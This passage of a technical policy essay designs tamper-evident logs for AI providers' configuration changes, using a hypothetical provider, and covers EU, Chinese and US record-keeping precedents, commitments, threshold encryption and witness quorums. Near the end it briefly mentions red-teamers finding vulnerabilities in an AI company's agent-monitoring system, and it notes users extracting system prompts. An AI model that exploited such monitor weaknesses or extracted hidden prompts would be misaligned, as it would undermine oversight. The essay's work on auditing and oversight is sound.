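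This gap is odd because several of the Act's rules depend on whether a system has changed. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The grace period for systems already on the market also ends when their design changes significantly, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. An authority would have to rely largely on the provider's own files to date such a change.

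The logging duties have not started yet because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies.

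### What goes into the EU database

The Act also provides for a database that a public body hosts. Under *Article 71*, the European Commission sets up and controls the database, and providers enter their own data. Most of the data must be public and machine-readable.

A provider must register a stand-alone high-risk system before putting it on the market. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an online form to which the provider attaches its declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Providers that consider their system exempt from the high-risk rules must register it too, though the Omnibus shortened their form. Systems that control roads, water or electricity go into national databases instead. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49* shows that some systems used in policing, migration and border control are registered in a section that only the Commission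 and certain national authorities can access.

The form identifies a product and the company responsible for it, but has no field for a hash of the weights or the system prompt. Providers must keep the information current, but Article 71 does not require the Commission to preserve earlier versions, sign checkpoints or admit outside witnesses. If the recruitment firm rewrote its instructions in 2029, the database could lawfully show only the new ones.

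artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 71* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the article on the database began to apply, more than a year before the main rules for the systems it will list.

### China's algorithm registry

China comes somewhat closer to a duty to report changes. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launch, the provider must file its name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. If this information changes, the provider must update it within ten working days. Rules from 2023 extended this duty to generative AI services that can influence the public in the same ways.

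The public sees a filing number, the names of the algorithm and the company, and a short description of how the algorithm works and what it is for. The authorities do not publish the self-assessment. A new system prompt would often not change any answer on the form, so the duty to update probably does not apply to many of the changes that a configuration log would record.

### The Commission's database of content decisions

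The best evidence about regulator-hosted records comes from social media. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an online platform that removes a post or restricts an account must tell the user why and send a copy of that explanation to a public database run by the European Commission. The *DSA Transparency Database* counted about 3.8 billion of these statements from 367 platforms over 180 days in 2026, or about 21 million a day. Ten AI providers each making ten configuration changes a day would produce 100 entries a day.

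The quality of the entries is much worse. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the 630 million statements that eight large platforms submitted in the second half of 2025 with the totals in the periodic reports they must also publish. Those reports have followed a common template since July 2025, so the comparison could be done by computer. The table's two columns, which should match, give each source's count, in millions, of the actions platforms took on their own initiative against content that broke their terms of service.

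| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

YouTube's report shows more than 170 times as many actions as the database does. Its two figures for advertisements nearly agree, at 48.25 million and 48.98 million, so the company can evidently report consistently. Snapchat's error is in the opposite direction for actions that followed complaints about illegal content, with about 1.76 million in the database and 2,961 in Snapchat's report.

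X did worst. Nearly all its statements concerned synthetic media, and nearly all described a decision made without automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. They gave X's database entries the minimum score of 1 out of 5 and its reports 4.67, and suspect that separate teams produce the two. The entries and reports had already contradicted each other on automation two years earlier. *Trading nuance for scale*, an earlier study, notes that in 2023 researchers found X claiming purely manual moderation in the database while its own reports mentioned automated tools.

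Entries also arrived late. The DSA requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay", but the median delay after a decision was 30.9 days for X and 17.6 days for TikTok. If Fernhill could take a month to log a change, it could weaken a filter for two weeks and restore it before the first entry appeared. A rule for configuration logs should therefore require each change to be logged before it takes effect.

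This doesn't prove that the platforms lied, since some of the discrepancies may come from different ways of counting. The Commission has also opened proceedings against several large platforms over alleged compliance failures, including on transparency. But the database enforces a fixed format, and hundreds of thousands of implausible statements still passed that check. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.58 billion moderation actions from the months around the 2024 European election. Trujillo and colleagues cite it as evidence that platforms still relied on generic categories a year after the database opened.

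Researchers found these errors because the platforms had to report the same activity twice. A regulator could likewise require Fernhill to publish how many times it had changed each part of fern-3 every six months. A large difference between these counts and the number of log entries would need an explanation. Matching numbers would be weaker evidence, since Fernhill could derive both from the same incomplete records.

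### The trading record that the SEC ordered

American regulators took a different approach with the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a record of orders for US shares and options. It records each order's origin, routing, changes, and execution or cancellation, and identifies the customer. The idea gained support after the Flash Crash of May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes and regulators struggled to reconstruct what had happened.

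The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not host the audit trail. In July 2012 it ordered the stock exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own supervisory body, to draw up a plan for it. The SEC approved the plan in November 2016, according to an exchange's filing with the agency. A company, CAT LLC, is responsible for the audit trail, and an Operating Committee sets its fees. Grygo's *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System* reports that a FINRA subsidiary oversees the daily work.

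The trail has a yearly operating budget of about $188 million, according to Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026*. CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) lists $21.4 million for cloud hosting in the first quarter and assigns two thirds of the projected fees to brokers and one third to the exchanges and FINRA. The industry has fought over the costs for years. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier funding model, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025).

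In March 2026 the SEC approved cost cuts. The main ones let the operators delete data older than three years, take longer to process new data, and stop some of their reporting, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). The SEC estimated that its measures would save up to $94.1 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. Most additions that would materially raise the cost will now need the SEC's approval.

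Critics have also objected to collecting the trading records of millions of people in one place, where a thief or an overzealous official could search them. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and years of birth of most individual customers. The 2026 cuts let the operators delete customer data they already had, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves CAT NMS Plan Amendments to Reduce Costs*. The SEC then asked for public comments on the whole system, including its privacy and security, by 22 June 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Wall Street Slashes Costs on Trade Tracking System*.

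The cost is a poor guide for AI configuration, because the log would be small. A hundred entries a day, at a generous kilobyte each, add up to only 36.5 megabytes a year. The deletions are a better warning, because they show that a record kept by order of a regulator lasts only as long as the regulator wants it to. A Merkle tree can limit the damage of a deletion. If the operator of Fernhill's log deleted the text of d0 but kept its leaf hash, L0, it could still compute R4 and prove every other entry was in the log. Anyone who had saved d0 could also prove their copy was genuine.

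### What hosting would add to the regulator's powers

The main advantage of involving a regulator is that it can compel companies to log, which makes it the most plausible candidate for the role that Chrome plays with certificates. A law could forbid Fernhill from serving an unlogged configuration and impose a fine for a false entry. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office would be the natural enforcer, because the Omnibus makes it solely responsible, with some exceptions, for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

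But a regulator can make logging compulsory without hosting the log. The SEC obtained its audit trail by ordering others to build it. A law could likewise require Fernhill to submit its entries to any log that meets published standards, and penalize omissions. The case for having a regulator host the log therefore has to rest on independence from the provider and on permanence.

If a regulator hosted the log, the log would be independent of Fernhill. Fernhill would still sign each entry with its own key, so the regulator could not invent d3′, the version with the stricter filter. Fernhill could not put d3′ into a private tree without the regulator's help. The two would therefore have to work together to show the hospital a false entry.

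The regulator could, however, make a true entry disappear. Suppose that before an election a minister persuades Fernhill to install a system prompt that steers fern-3 away from a scandal. Fernhill logs the new prompt as d4. A journalist notices that the prompt changed a week before the vote and asks why. The minister then leans on the regulator, which replaces d4 with the next routine entry, d5:

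```
Before:  R5  = H(1 ‖ R4 ‖ L4)
After:   R5* = H(1 ‖ R4 ‖ L5)
```

Both trees have five entries and are consistent with R4. If the regulator alone signs checkpoints, it can give R5* to every new reader, and the journalist can expose the switch only if she saved the signed checkpoint with root R5. Outside witnesses that had cosigned R5 would refuse to cosign R5*, but they could not help if the regulator had kept d4 out of the tree from the start. Customers' software could catch that omission if it demanded an inclusion proof before accepting an answer from the new configuration.

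This scenario is invented, but any government that both uses AI services and supervises them has the same conflict of interest. China's registry belongs to the Cyberspace Administration, which also enforces the country's online censorship. A log hosted by a regulator therefore needs outside witnesses as much as Fernhill's own log does.

Theft is a smaller danger if the log holds only hashes. An intruder would learn when each provider changed its models, and might obtain the key that signs checkpoints. If the regulator also collected the prompts, filters and weights, it would hold the whole industry's trade secrets in one place. Critics objected to the audit trail's customer data for the same reason.

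Governments are also slow. The SEC took more than four years to go from its order to an approved plan, and the AI Act's logging duties have slipped by sixteen months for stand-alone systems. The DSA database shows that a public body can build and run a large system, but the Commission introduced the common template for platforms' reports only in 2025, nearly two years after the database opened. AI providers add new kinds of components more often than that. If the law fixed the fields of a log entry, Fernhill might have nowhere to record a new kind of component.

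### The regulator as a witness or a mirror

A regulator can avoid most of these problems by letting Fernhill or an independent operator host the log and taking a smaller role itself.

| Regulator's role | What it holds | Harm it could do | If its server fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Every entry and the log's signing key | Leave out, delay or remove entries | Fernhill cannot log a change |
| Witness | The latest checkpoint | Refuse to cosign, or help a dishonest operator split the log | Other witnesses can complete the quorum |
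| Mirror | A copy of every entry | The same as a witness, and withhold its copy | Other copies remain available |

Witnessing is the easiest role for a regulator to take on, because the software already exists and the regulator would need neither the providers' secrets nor a nine-figure budget. A regulator under political pressure could withhold its cosignature, but it could not remove entry d4 from anyone's log.

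A customer's trust policy should count the regulator as one witness among several. If the policy required the regulator's cosignature, the regulator could block any change to fern-3 by doing nothing, and an outage at a government data centre could delay an urgent safety fix. If people want a regulator to be able to stop a release, it should do so by an order that gives reasons and that Fernhill can challenge in court, because no one can tell from a missing signature whether the cause is a political decision or a broken server.

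A regulator that only witnessed the log would accept entries without reading them, which is the main weakness of the DSA database. If it mirrored the log, it would have every entry on its own computers, and its staff could search the entries without telling Fernhill what they were looking for.

A mirror is also a good starting point for inspections. Suppose the regulator doubts what Fernhill recorded in d3:

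1. An inspector orders Fernhill to hand over the system prompt that was in force on 14 September.
2. She hashes the file and compares the result with the hash in the mirrored entry, 52d9…e310.
3. If they differ, Fernhill has either handed over the wrong file or logged a false hash.
4. If they match, she checks the servers themselves, or their attestations, to find out whether fern-3 is using that prompt now.

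The inspector could not verify the safety filter. Fernhill's entry gives only the filter's version number, 8, so Fernhill could hand over any file and call it filter 8. A regulator that approves the format of the entries should require a hash for every component.

In most countries, a regulator could probably copy and cosign a public log without a new law, so it could begin with any provider that already publishes one. The inspector's order needs a legal basis, which the AI Act partly supplies. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to demonstrate their compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request, but a general-purpose chatbot often falls outside that category.

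## Can entries stay secret from everyone except auditors?

An inspector can compare Fernhill's system prompt with its logged hash without showing the prompt to anyone else. But if the hashed text is short, the public hash can reveal it. Suppose Fernhill treats its sampling settings as a trade secret and logs only their hash. If temperature runs from 0 to 2 and top-p from 0 to 1, both in steps of 0.01, there are 201 × 101 = 20,301 possible pairs. A rival with a laptop can hash them all in under a second and see which one matches.

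Longer texts can leak too. Users sometimes get a chatbot to repeat parts of its system prompt, and a rival who had all but one line of the prompt could try different versions of that line until the hash matched. A plain hash of the weights could also reveal that fern-3 is a renamed open model, because anyone can download the open models and hash them.

### How a commitment works

To prevent guessing, Fernhill can log a commitment instead. For each item m that it wants to hide, it picks a fresh random string r of 32 bytes, keeps r secret, and logs

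```
c = H(r ‖ m)
```

A rival who guesses m correctly can't confirm the guess without r, which has 2^256 possible values. Fernhill can't later claim that c stood for some other text m′, because it would need an r′ for which H(r′ ‖ m′) also equals c, and nobody knows a practical way to find one.

An auditor who wants to see the system prompt behind d3 opens the commitment as follows:

1. She takes c from the public entry and checks the entry's inclusion proof.
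2. She obtains r and m from whoever holds them.
3. She checks that r is exactly 32 bytes long, hashes r ‖ m and compares the result with c.
4. If they match, m is the text that Fernhill committed to, and she can read it.

The length check stops Fernhill from passing off part of the prompt as part of r. If r could be any length and the prompt were "Never discuss prices", Fernhill could present "Never" as the end of r and claim that the prompt was "discuss prices". The hash would be the same. For a similar reason, m should include the names of the service and the component. Meta's private artifacts left out file names, which allowed two prompts to be swapped.

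Fernhill should make a separate commitment for each component, so that an auditor checking the filter doesn't have to see the prompt. With plain hashes, a reader can tell that the weights stayed the same from one entry to the next, but with fresh random values, two commitments to the same weights look unrelated. Fernhill can solve this by repeating the old commitment until the component changes.

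### Three places for the contents

Somebody has to keep r and m for years, because nobody can open c without r. Fernhill can keep them itself or deposit them with an escrow agent, a company that holds material for others and releases it under agreed conditions. Fernhill can also encrypt them so that several auditors have to combine their keys to read them.

| | Fernhill keeps the contents | An escrow agent keeps them | Auditors hold keys to an encrypted copy |
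|---|---|---|---|
| Fernhill withholds them | An auditor sees the refusal but cannot open the entry | The agent reports a missing deposit | Anyone can see that the encrypted file is missing |
| Fernhill supplies rubbish | The hash check fails when an auditor asks | The hash check fails on the day of the deposit | Nobody notices until enough auditors decrypt the file |
| Fernhill goes bankrupt | The contents may disappear with its servers | The agent still has them, if somebody pays it | The contents survive if enough auditors still have their keys |

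Keeping the contents at Fernhill costs least, and no outsider can leak them. But Fernhill could claim to have lost an embarrassing prompt, so a contract or law should treat a failure to open an entry as seriously as a false entry. That rule would help little after a bankruptcy, when a liquidator may already have sold or wiped the servers.

Software buyers have long used escrow agents for this reason. A firm that depends on a vendor's program has the vendor deposit the source code with an agent, so that the firm can maintain the program if the vendor fails. For a configuration log, the agent could hash each deposit on arrival and sign a receipt if the hash matched c. Customers' software would then reject any entry without a receipt. The agent needs no knowledge of AI to do this, but a provider could still deposit a harmless prompt that fern-3 never uses, and only evidence from the servers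 would expose that. An agent that served many providers would also attract attackers, since one break-in could reveal all their prompts.

### Keys that work only in combination

With the third option, any t of n auditors can read a deposit together, and fewer than t learn nothing. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement in which researchers could study an especially sensitive model only if several parties approved. They compare such controls to a safe-deposit box with several locks.

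Take three auditors, any two of whom are enough. They share a private key x, whose public key is Y = G^x, where G is a public value of the same kind as in CoSi. Each auditor has one point on a straight line that starts at x and has a random slope a:

```
x1 = x + a        x2 = x + 2a        x3 = x + 3a
```

Auditor 1 cannot work out x from x1, because every possible x fits some slope. Two points determine the line, and so x = 2·x1 − x2. The auditors can decrypt a deposit without ever calculating x:

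1. Fernhill picks a random number k and encrypts r and m under a key that it derives from Y^k. It stores A = G^k with the encrypted file.
2. Auditor 1 computes A^(x1), and auditor 2 computes A^(x2).
3. They combine the two results:

```
(A^x1)² / A^x2  =  A^(2·x1 − x2)  =  A^x  =  G^(k·x)  =  Y^k
```

4. They decrypt the file with Y^k and check that H(r ‖ m) equals c.

A higher threshold needs a curve instead of a line. A threshold of three auditors out of five would use a parabola, because three points determine one. The auditors should also generate their shares jointly, since anyone who handed them out would know x.

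Anyone can store the encrypted file, including the log's mirrors, and no single organisation can read it. Fernhill should put a hash of the file in the log entry so that it can't later claim the auditors decrypted a different file. If two of the three auditors lose their keys, the deposits become unreadable, and if two collude, they can read everything without anyone noticing. A future quantum computer could also break this kind of encryption, which is a reason not to post the files on public mirrors if their contents must stay secret for decades.

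### How many deposits should auditors open?

An escrow agent that sees the contents can hash every deposit. Auditors who hold shared keys will probably open only some deposits, since each opening takes several people's time. Under any of the three arrangements, auditors who want to read the files closely and compare them with evidence from the servers would have to sample.

Suppose that a share p of the deposits is bad and the auditors open s of them at random. Each opening has a probability of 1 − p of turning up a good deposit, so the probability of finding at least one bad one is about

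```
P = 1 − (1 − p)^s
```

If p = 5%, auditors who open 20 deposits have about a 64% chance of finding at least one bad one (1 − 0.95^20), and those who open 60 have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60). The true figures are slightly higher because the auditors wouldn't open the same deposit twice. For example, if five out of 100 deposits were bad, the chance with 20 openings would be 68%.

If Fernhill makes ten changes a day, it makes 3,650 deposits a year. The chance of catching it falls quickly when fewer of them are bad:

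| Bad deposits in a year | 20 openings | 60 openings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 183) | 64% | 95% |
| 1% (about 37) | 18% | 45% |
| Only one | 0.5% | 1.6% |

Random checks are therefore good at finding carelessness or habitual cheating, but close to useless against one well-chosen lie, such as the entry that falsely promises the hospital a stricter filter. To catch such a lie, auditors need to open particular entries after a complaint or a leak, or around a sensitive date such as an election.

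The auditors should choose which deposits to inspect only after Fernhill has made them. If Fernhill knew the sample in advance, it could be honest about only those deposits. The auditors should also count a refusal to open a deposit as a bad deposit. Otherwise Fernhill would refuse whenever revealing the contents would hurt it more than refusing.

### Why the SEC stopped insisting on an outsider

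The SEC's Rule 17a-4 used to require American brokers that stored their records electronically to have a third party who could download them. The third party promised in writing to give regulators the records if the broker failed to do so.

The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains why this changed. Critics had called the requirement outdated and argued that outside access to brokers' systems and client information needlessly exposed firms to data leaks and cyberattacks. In 2021 the SEC proposed replacing the third party with a senior officer of the broker. NCC Group, which later reviewed WhatsApp's AI service, objected that regulators' independent access to the records gave brokers a clear incentive to cooperate.

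As a compromise, the SEC has let brokers choose either an unaffiliated third party or one of their own executives since 2023. The executive must be able to produce the records, personally or through specialists on staff, and remains responsible even after delegating the work.

The old rule also let a broker deposit its file formats and source code with an escrow agent instead of keeping ready the information regulators would need to read its records. The SEC removed this option too, and nobody commented on the proposal to remove it, which suggests that few brokers depended on it.

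An executive would be a poor substitute for an outsider for an AI configuration log, because an auditor's main worry is that Fernhill's management may be lying. The SEC's reasons also apply less strongly here. Brokers objected to giving an outsider access to live systems full of client data. An escrow agent would only receive copies of a few small files, and it couldn't read them if the keys were shared.

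An escrow contract could borrow some safeguards from the amended rule. A cloud company that holds a broker's records must promise not to impede regulators or a trustee winding up the broker. The law firm Goodwin (2022) adds that contract terms allowing a service provider to withhold, delete or discard records are inconsistent with the rule. Without a similar ban, Fernhill's escrow agent could delete the deposits if Fernhill stopped paying its bills.

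### Who could be the auditors in late 2026?

No law yet assigns anyone to open configuration logs, but Illinois will require a related audit. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation.

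These audits mainly concern the safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The developer must comply with this document, so if Fernhill promised an escrowed log in its framework, the auditor would presumably have to check that Fernhill kept one.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but lets the developer forbid notes and copies and require the auditor to work on its premises. These restrictions make opening a commitment harder. If the auditor had to hash the prompt on Fernhill's computer, a doctored program could display the expected c whatever the file contained. She would need to use her own computer, and perhaps leave it locked up at Fernhill afterwards.

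The developer picks and pays the auditor, though the payment can't depend on the result. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that in May, before the bill passed, the Republican leader in the state senate complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from being the auditor. Lawmakers then amended the bill, and it now requires the auditor to have experience with specialists in frontier model safety.

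The state will see less than the auditor. Developers must publish the audit report and send it to two state offices, but they can redact it first. According to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. If the auditor missed a false entry, there might be no other outside reader to catch it.

California has no registered AI auditors yet. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of a September law that requires the state to open a registry by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may assess the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. They must report any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, so an auditor would have to record a commitment that Fernhill refused to open. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the audited company.

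A second California law, SB 813, creates a voluntary scheme for independent organisations that assess AI systems. It takes effect in January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

Embedded evaluators might arrive sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator on site could compare the log with the servers on the day a filter changes, while an annual auditor might come months later. However, these promises are voluntary, and a company could presumably decide how much its evaluators saw.

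Some outsiders already read AI companies' confidential material. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, an unredacted copy of the report, and the review discusses the redactions in the public version. In May, METR (2026) said that part of another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee tested OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This work shows that evaluators can see a company's secrets and still criticise it publicly, though none of it involved opening a configuration log.

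### Audits inside protected hardware

Every auditor who reads Fernhill's prompts could leak them. Bluemke and colleagues call this the "recursive oversight problem", because an overseer with access to secrets also needs overseeing. One possible remedy is to have a program read the secrets inside protected hardware and report only its findings:

1. The auditor writes a test program, and Fernhill checks that it will reveal only the agreed answer.
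2. A protected server loads the program and supplies an attestation, so both sides know which program is running.
3. Fernhill sends r, m and any other files in a form that only this server can decrypt.
4. The program checks that H(r ‖ m) equals c and then runs the test. It might look for sponsors' names in the prompt, for example.
5. The server returns the answer with an attestation that covers the program, c and the result.

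OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* proposes a system like this. The auditor writes code using fake versions of the company's data, and the company decides whether to run it on the real data. Several organisations can also load their data into a shared protected server, where each can veto the others' uses of its data.

OpenMined prefers hardware partly because it thinks trusted intermediaries are hard to find. A firm that understood both hospitals and banks well enough to protect their data would probably work in one of those industries and so have a conflict of interest. Likewise, an escrow agent or auditor that understands AI deployment may well have an AI provider as a customer.

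A company that can veto questions can refuse any question it doesn't want to answer, so a mandatory audit would have to limit the grounds for refusal. But Fernhill would have some good reasons to refuse. For example, an auditor who could ask unlimited yes-or-no questions could recover the whole prompt one letter at a time.

A program also checks only for what its author thought of, whereas a person reading the prompt might notice an instruction nobody expected. Human auditors should therefore read prompts and filter rules directly. Protected hardware makes more sense for weights, because nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers and because it avoids giving an escrow agent a copy of the model, which thieves would want to steal.

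### What the public loses

If the log entries for the unauthorised 1.1.1.1 certificates had been commitments, members of the public could not have found them at all.

Commitments also make it easier to lie to the hospital, because Fernhill's own engineers could no longer recognise a false entry. Fernhill could add an entry just for the hospital and give only the hospital the r and m to open it, so everyone else would see a meaningless string. To limit this, each entry should state in plain text the service, the customers it covers, the date and the component that changed, and the commitment should hide only the component's contents.

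Secrecy matters most for weights, which are a provider's most valuable property, and for detailed descriptions of safety filters, which could help people evade the filters. The case for secrecy is weaker for system prompts, since Anthropic and xAI already publish some of theirs, and I doubt that many sampling settings are worth hiding.

Secrecy can also have a time limit. Fernhill could publish r and m for each prompt 90 days after replacing it, and anyone could then check the text against the old commitment. A prompt that steered fern-3 away from a scandal before an election would come out too late to inform voters, but whoever wrote it would know it would become public. Fernhill could restrict weights, and any filters still in use, to auditors for longer.

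## How many independent parties does it take to stop collusion?

When customers required three cosignatures out of five, Fernhill failed to deceive the hospital only because W3 refused to sign a second version of the log. One corrupt witness is therefore enough to defeat that rule. Requiring four cosignatures out of five withstands two corrupt witnesses.

### Counting cosignatures

Say there are n witnesses, f of them are corrupt, and customers require k cosignatures. An honest witness signs only one of two conflicting histories, while a corrupt one signs both. The most cosignatures Fernhill can collect for the two histories together is

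```
(n − f) + 2f  =  n + f
```

It needs k for each history, or 2k in all. If 2k ≤ n + f, Fernhill can share out the honest witnesses so that both histories reach k. To prevent this, customers need

```
k > (n + f) / 2
```

If one of five witnesses is corrupt, Fernhill can collect six cosignatures, enough for two sets of three. Under a four-out-of-five rule, it needs two sets of four, or eight cosignatures. It can collect only seven with two corrupt witnesses, so it needs three.

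This assumes that Fernhill can choose which honest witnesses see which history. That is realistic because under *tlog witness* the log contacts the witnesses, and each witness checks a checkpoint only against its own record. If the honest witnesses compared checkpoints before signing, they would all cosign the same history, and the other would get only the f cosignatures of the corrupt witnesses. Requiring three cosignatures out of five would then withstand two corrupt witnesses, but every new entry would have to wait for the comparison.

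A larger group of witnesses is no safer if only a bare majority has to cosign. In January 2025 Dahlberg, a developer at Glasklar, suggested requiring eight cosignatures from the 15 ArmoredWitness devices. Someone replied on the Sigsum mailing list that an attacker who controlled the log and a single device could split the log into two histories. The attacker would show each history to a different seven honest devices, and the corrupt device would add the eighth cosignature to both.

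Dahlberg answered that he meant the rule for users, and that monitors should behave differently. A stricter monitor does help. If the hospital accepts three cosignatures out of five but the monitor raises an alarm unless it sees all five, Fernhill again needs eight cosignatures for an undetected split, so the arrangement withstands two corrupt witnesses. When a witness is offline, the monitor raises a false alarm, but the hospital can keep working.

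### Corrupt witnesses and absent ones

A stricter rule for the hospital itself has a higher price. Under four out of five, Fernhill cannot log anything new while two witnesses are offline. The last column of this table assumes that each witness is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others:

| Rule | Corrupt witnesses it withstands | Offline witnesses it tolerates | Time without a quorum |
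|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 minutes a year |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 | 9 hours a year |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 0 | 18 days a year |

Old entries remain valid during an outage, so nine hours of downtime a year is tolerable for routine changes, but an urgent safety fix could be needed during those hours.

Sigsum users have faced the same choice. A maintainer preparing a software release with a three-out-of-five rule wondered whether to require all five witnesses, since they only had to be online when he made the release. Sigsum's developers advised against it because users would keep the policy for his next release, and a single missing witness would then block it. Some projects have still required every cosignature. In an example Rudberg gives, users of one version of the encryption tool age had to see cosignatures from both witnesses in its policy. Sigsum's two-out-of-three test policy handles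 outages better, but one corrupt witness could split a log under it.

Corrupt witnesses can also refuse to sign, perhaps to stop a competitor's release. To keep the log running without them, k can be no larger than n − f. Combining this with the rule against split views gives

```
(n + f) / 2  <  n − f        so        n > 3f
```

Customers therefore need at least four witnesses to cope with one that may either cheat or refuse, and seven to cope with two. In a post to the Sigsum mailing list, Möller worked out the smallest safe k for groups of up to ten, on the assumption that only k of the witnesses are honest:

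| Witnesses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

With three witnesses or fewer, all of them must sign, so none can be offline. He also warns that requiring signatures from five of eight witnesses does not mean five honest witnesses are enough. Under that rule, at least seven of the eight must be honest.

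In August 2026 the messaging app Signal introduced a log of its users' encryption keys, so that someone who broke into its servers could not secretly give Bob a false key for Alice. According to Trail of Bits (2026), a security firm that runs one of the log's auditors, the app requires all three auditors (Signal, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits) to have signed the log's history within the past seven days. If a signature is missing or older than that, the app displays a warning and automatic checking fails, but people can still compare keys by hand. The seven-day allowance means that a short outage does no harm, but it also lets a malicious server show different users different versions of the log for up to a week.

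The hospital could adopt a similar rule, such as accepting a new filter with three cosignatures but rejecting it if a fourth doesn't arrive within a day. One corrupt witness could then help Fernhill deceive the hospital for at most a day, which would be far too long for some uses and acceptable for others.

### Five witnesses with three owners

All these rules count witnesses as if each decided for itself. Suppose that each of the five has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The probability that three or more are corrupt, which defeats four out of five, is

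```
10 · 0.05³ · 0.95²  +  5 · 0.05⁴ · 0.95  +  0.05⁵  ≈  0.0012
```

or about 0.12%. Now suppose that one company owns three of the witnesses and has a 5% chance of being corrupt. If it is, all three are. The other two cannot defeat the rule by themselves, so the probability of failure is 5%, about 43 times as high.

The 5% is invented, but shared ownership increases the risk by a larger factor when the witnesses are more trustworthy. At 1% each, the probability is about 0.001% for five independent witnesses and 1% when one company owns three, a thousandfold difference.

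Shared software has the same effect as a shared owner. The reply about the 15 ArmoredWitness devices then accepted eight out of 15 as a reasonable starting point, because the easiest attack is probably a malicious software update, which could corrupt all the devices as easily as one.

Customers can avoid overcounting by grouping witnesses that are under common control. Each group has its own quorum, and the verifier requires a quorum of groups. A developer known as haydentherapper proposed this for Sigstore, the log for open-source software. The hospital could put Sigsum's three production witnesses in one group and the ArmoredWitness devices in another, and give IPng Networks and Geomys a group each. If it required three of the four groups, Fernhill would have to corrupt two organisations.

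The proposal allows an operator to run a group of servers in different regions and let any one of them sign for the group. If those servers keep separate records, Fernhill can send one history to the first server and another to the second, and the group will have endorsed both even though each server is honest. This agrees with the formula, since 2k is less than n when n = 3 and k = 1, even with no corrupt witnesses. A group without a shared record therefore needs a majority of its servers to sign. Google's staging witness has front ends in several regions, but they share a single database, so they should behave as one witness.

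Somebody must also protect the list of groups. haydentherapper worries that a log's operator might silently switch to a single witness under its own control, and proposes putting the list in a public file that only a quorum of keyholders can change. A reviewer objected that clients should control the policy themselves. The hospital would rely on somebody else's policy anyway, so the choice of keyholders matters more to it.

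### How to test independence

A different company name on each witness proves little. Six questions reveal most of the links that matter:

| Test | What to ask | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Does one company control both parties? | One parent owns the operators of all three witnesses in Sigsum's production policy |
| Funding | Could the provider close the witness by ending its payments? | Trail of Bits takes no payment from anyone for auditing Signal's log |
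| Hosting | Whose computers hold the signing key? | Google's staging witness runs on Google Cloud |
| Software | Who wrote the program, and who can update it? | IPng Networks runs witness software from Google's team |
| Staff | Can the same people operate both parties' systems? | Google's witness team also maintains Google's certificate logs |
| Contracts | What else do the parties buy from each other, and may the witness speak publicly? | Meta hired Trail of Bits to review WhatsApp's AI service |

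Different links between the parties cause different kinds of failure. A shared owner or administrator can order two witnesses to cheat. A shared host can take both offline, or steal both keys if it can read the machines' memory. A bug in shared software can make both accept a bad proof. Financial and contractual ties are more likely to keep a witness quiet after it finds something wrong.

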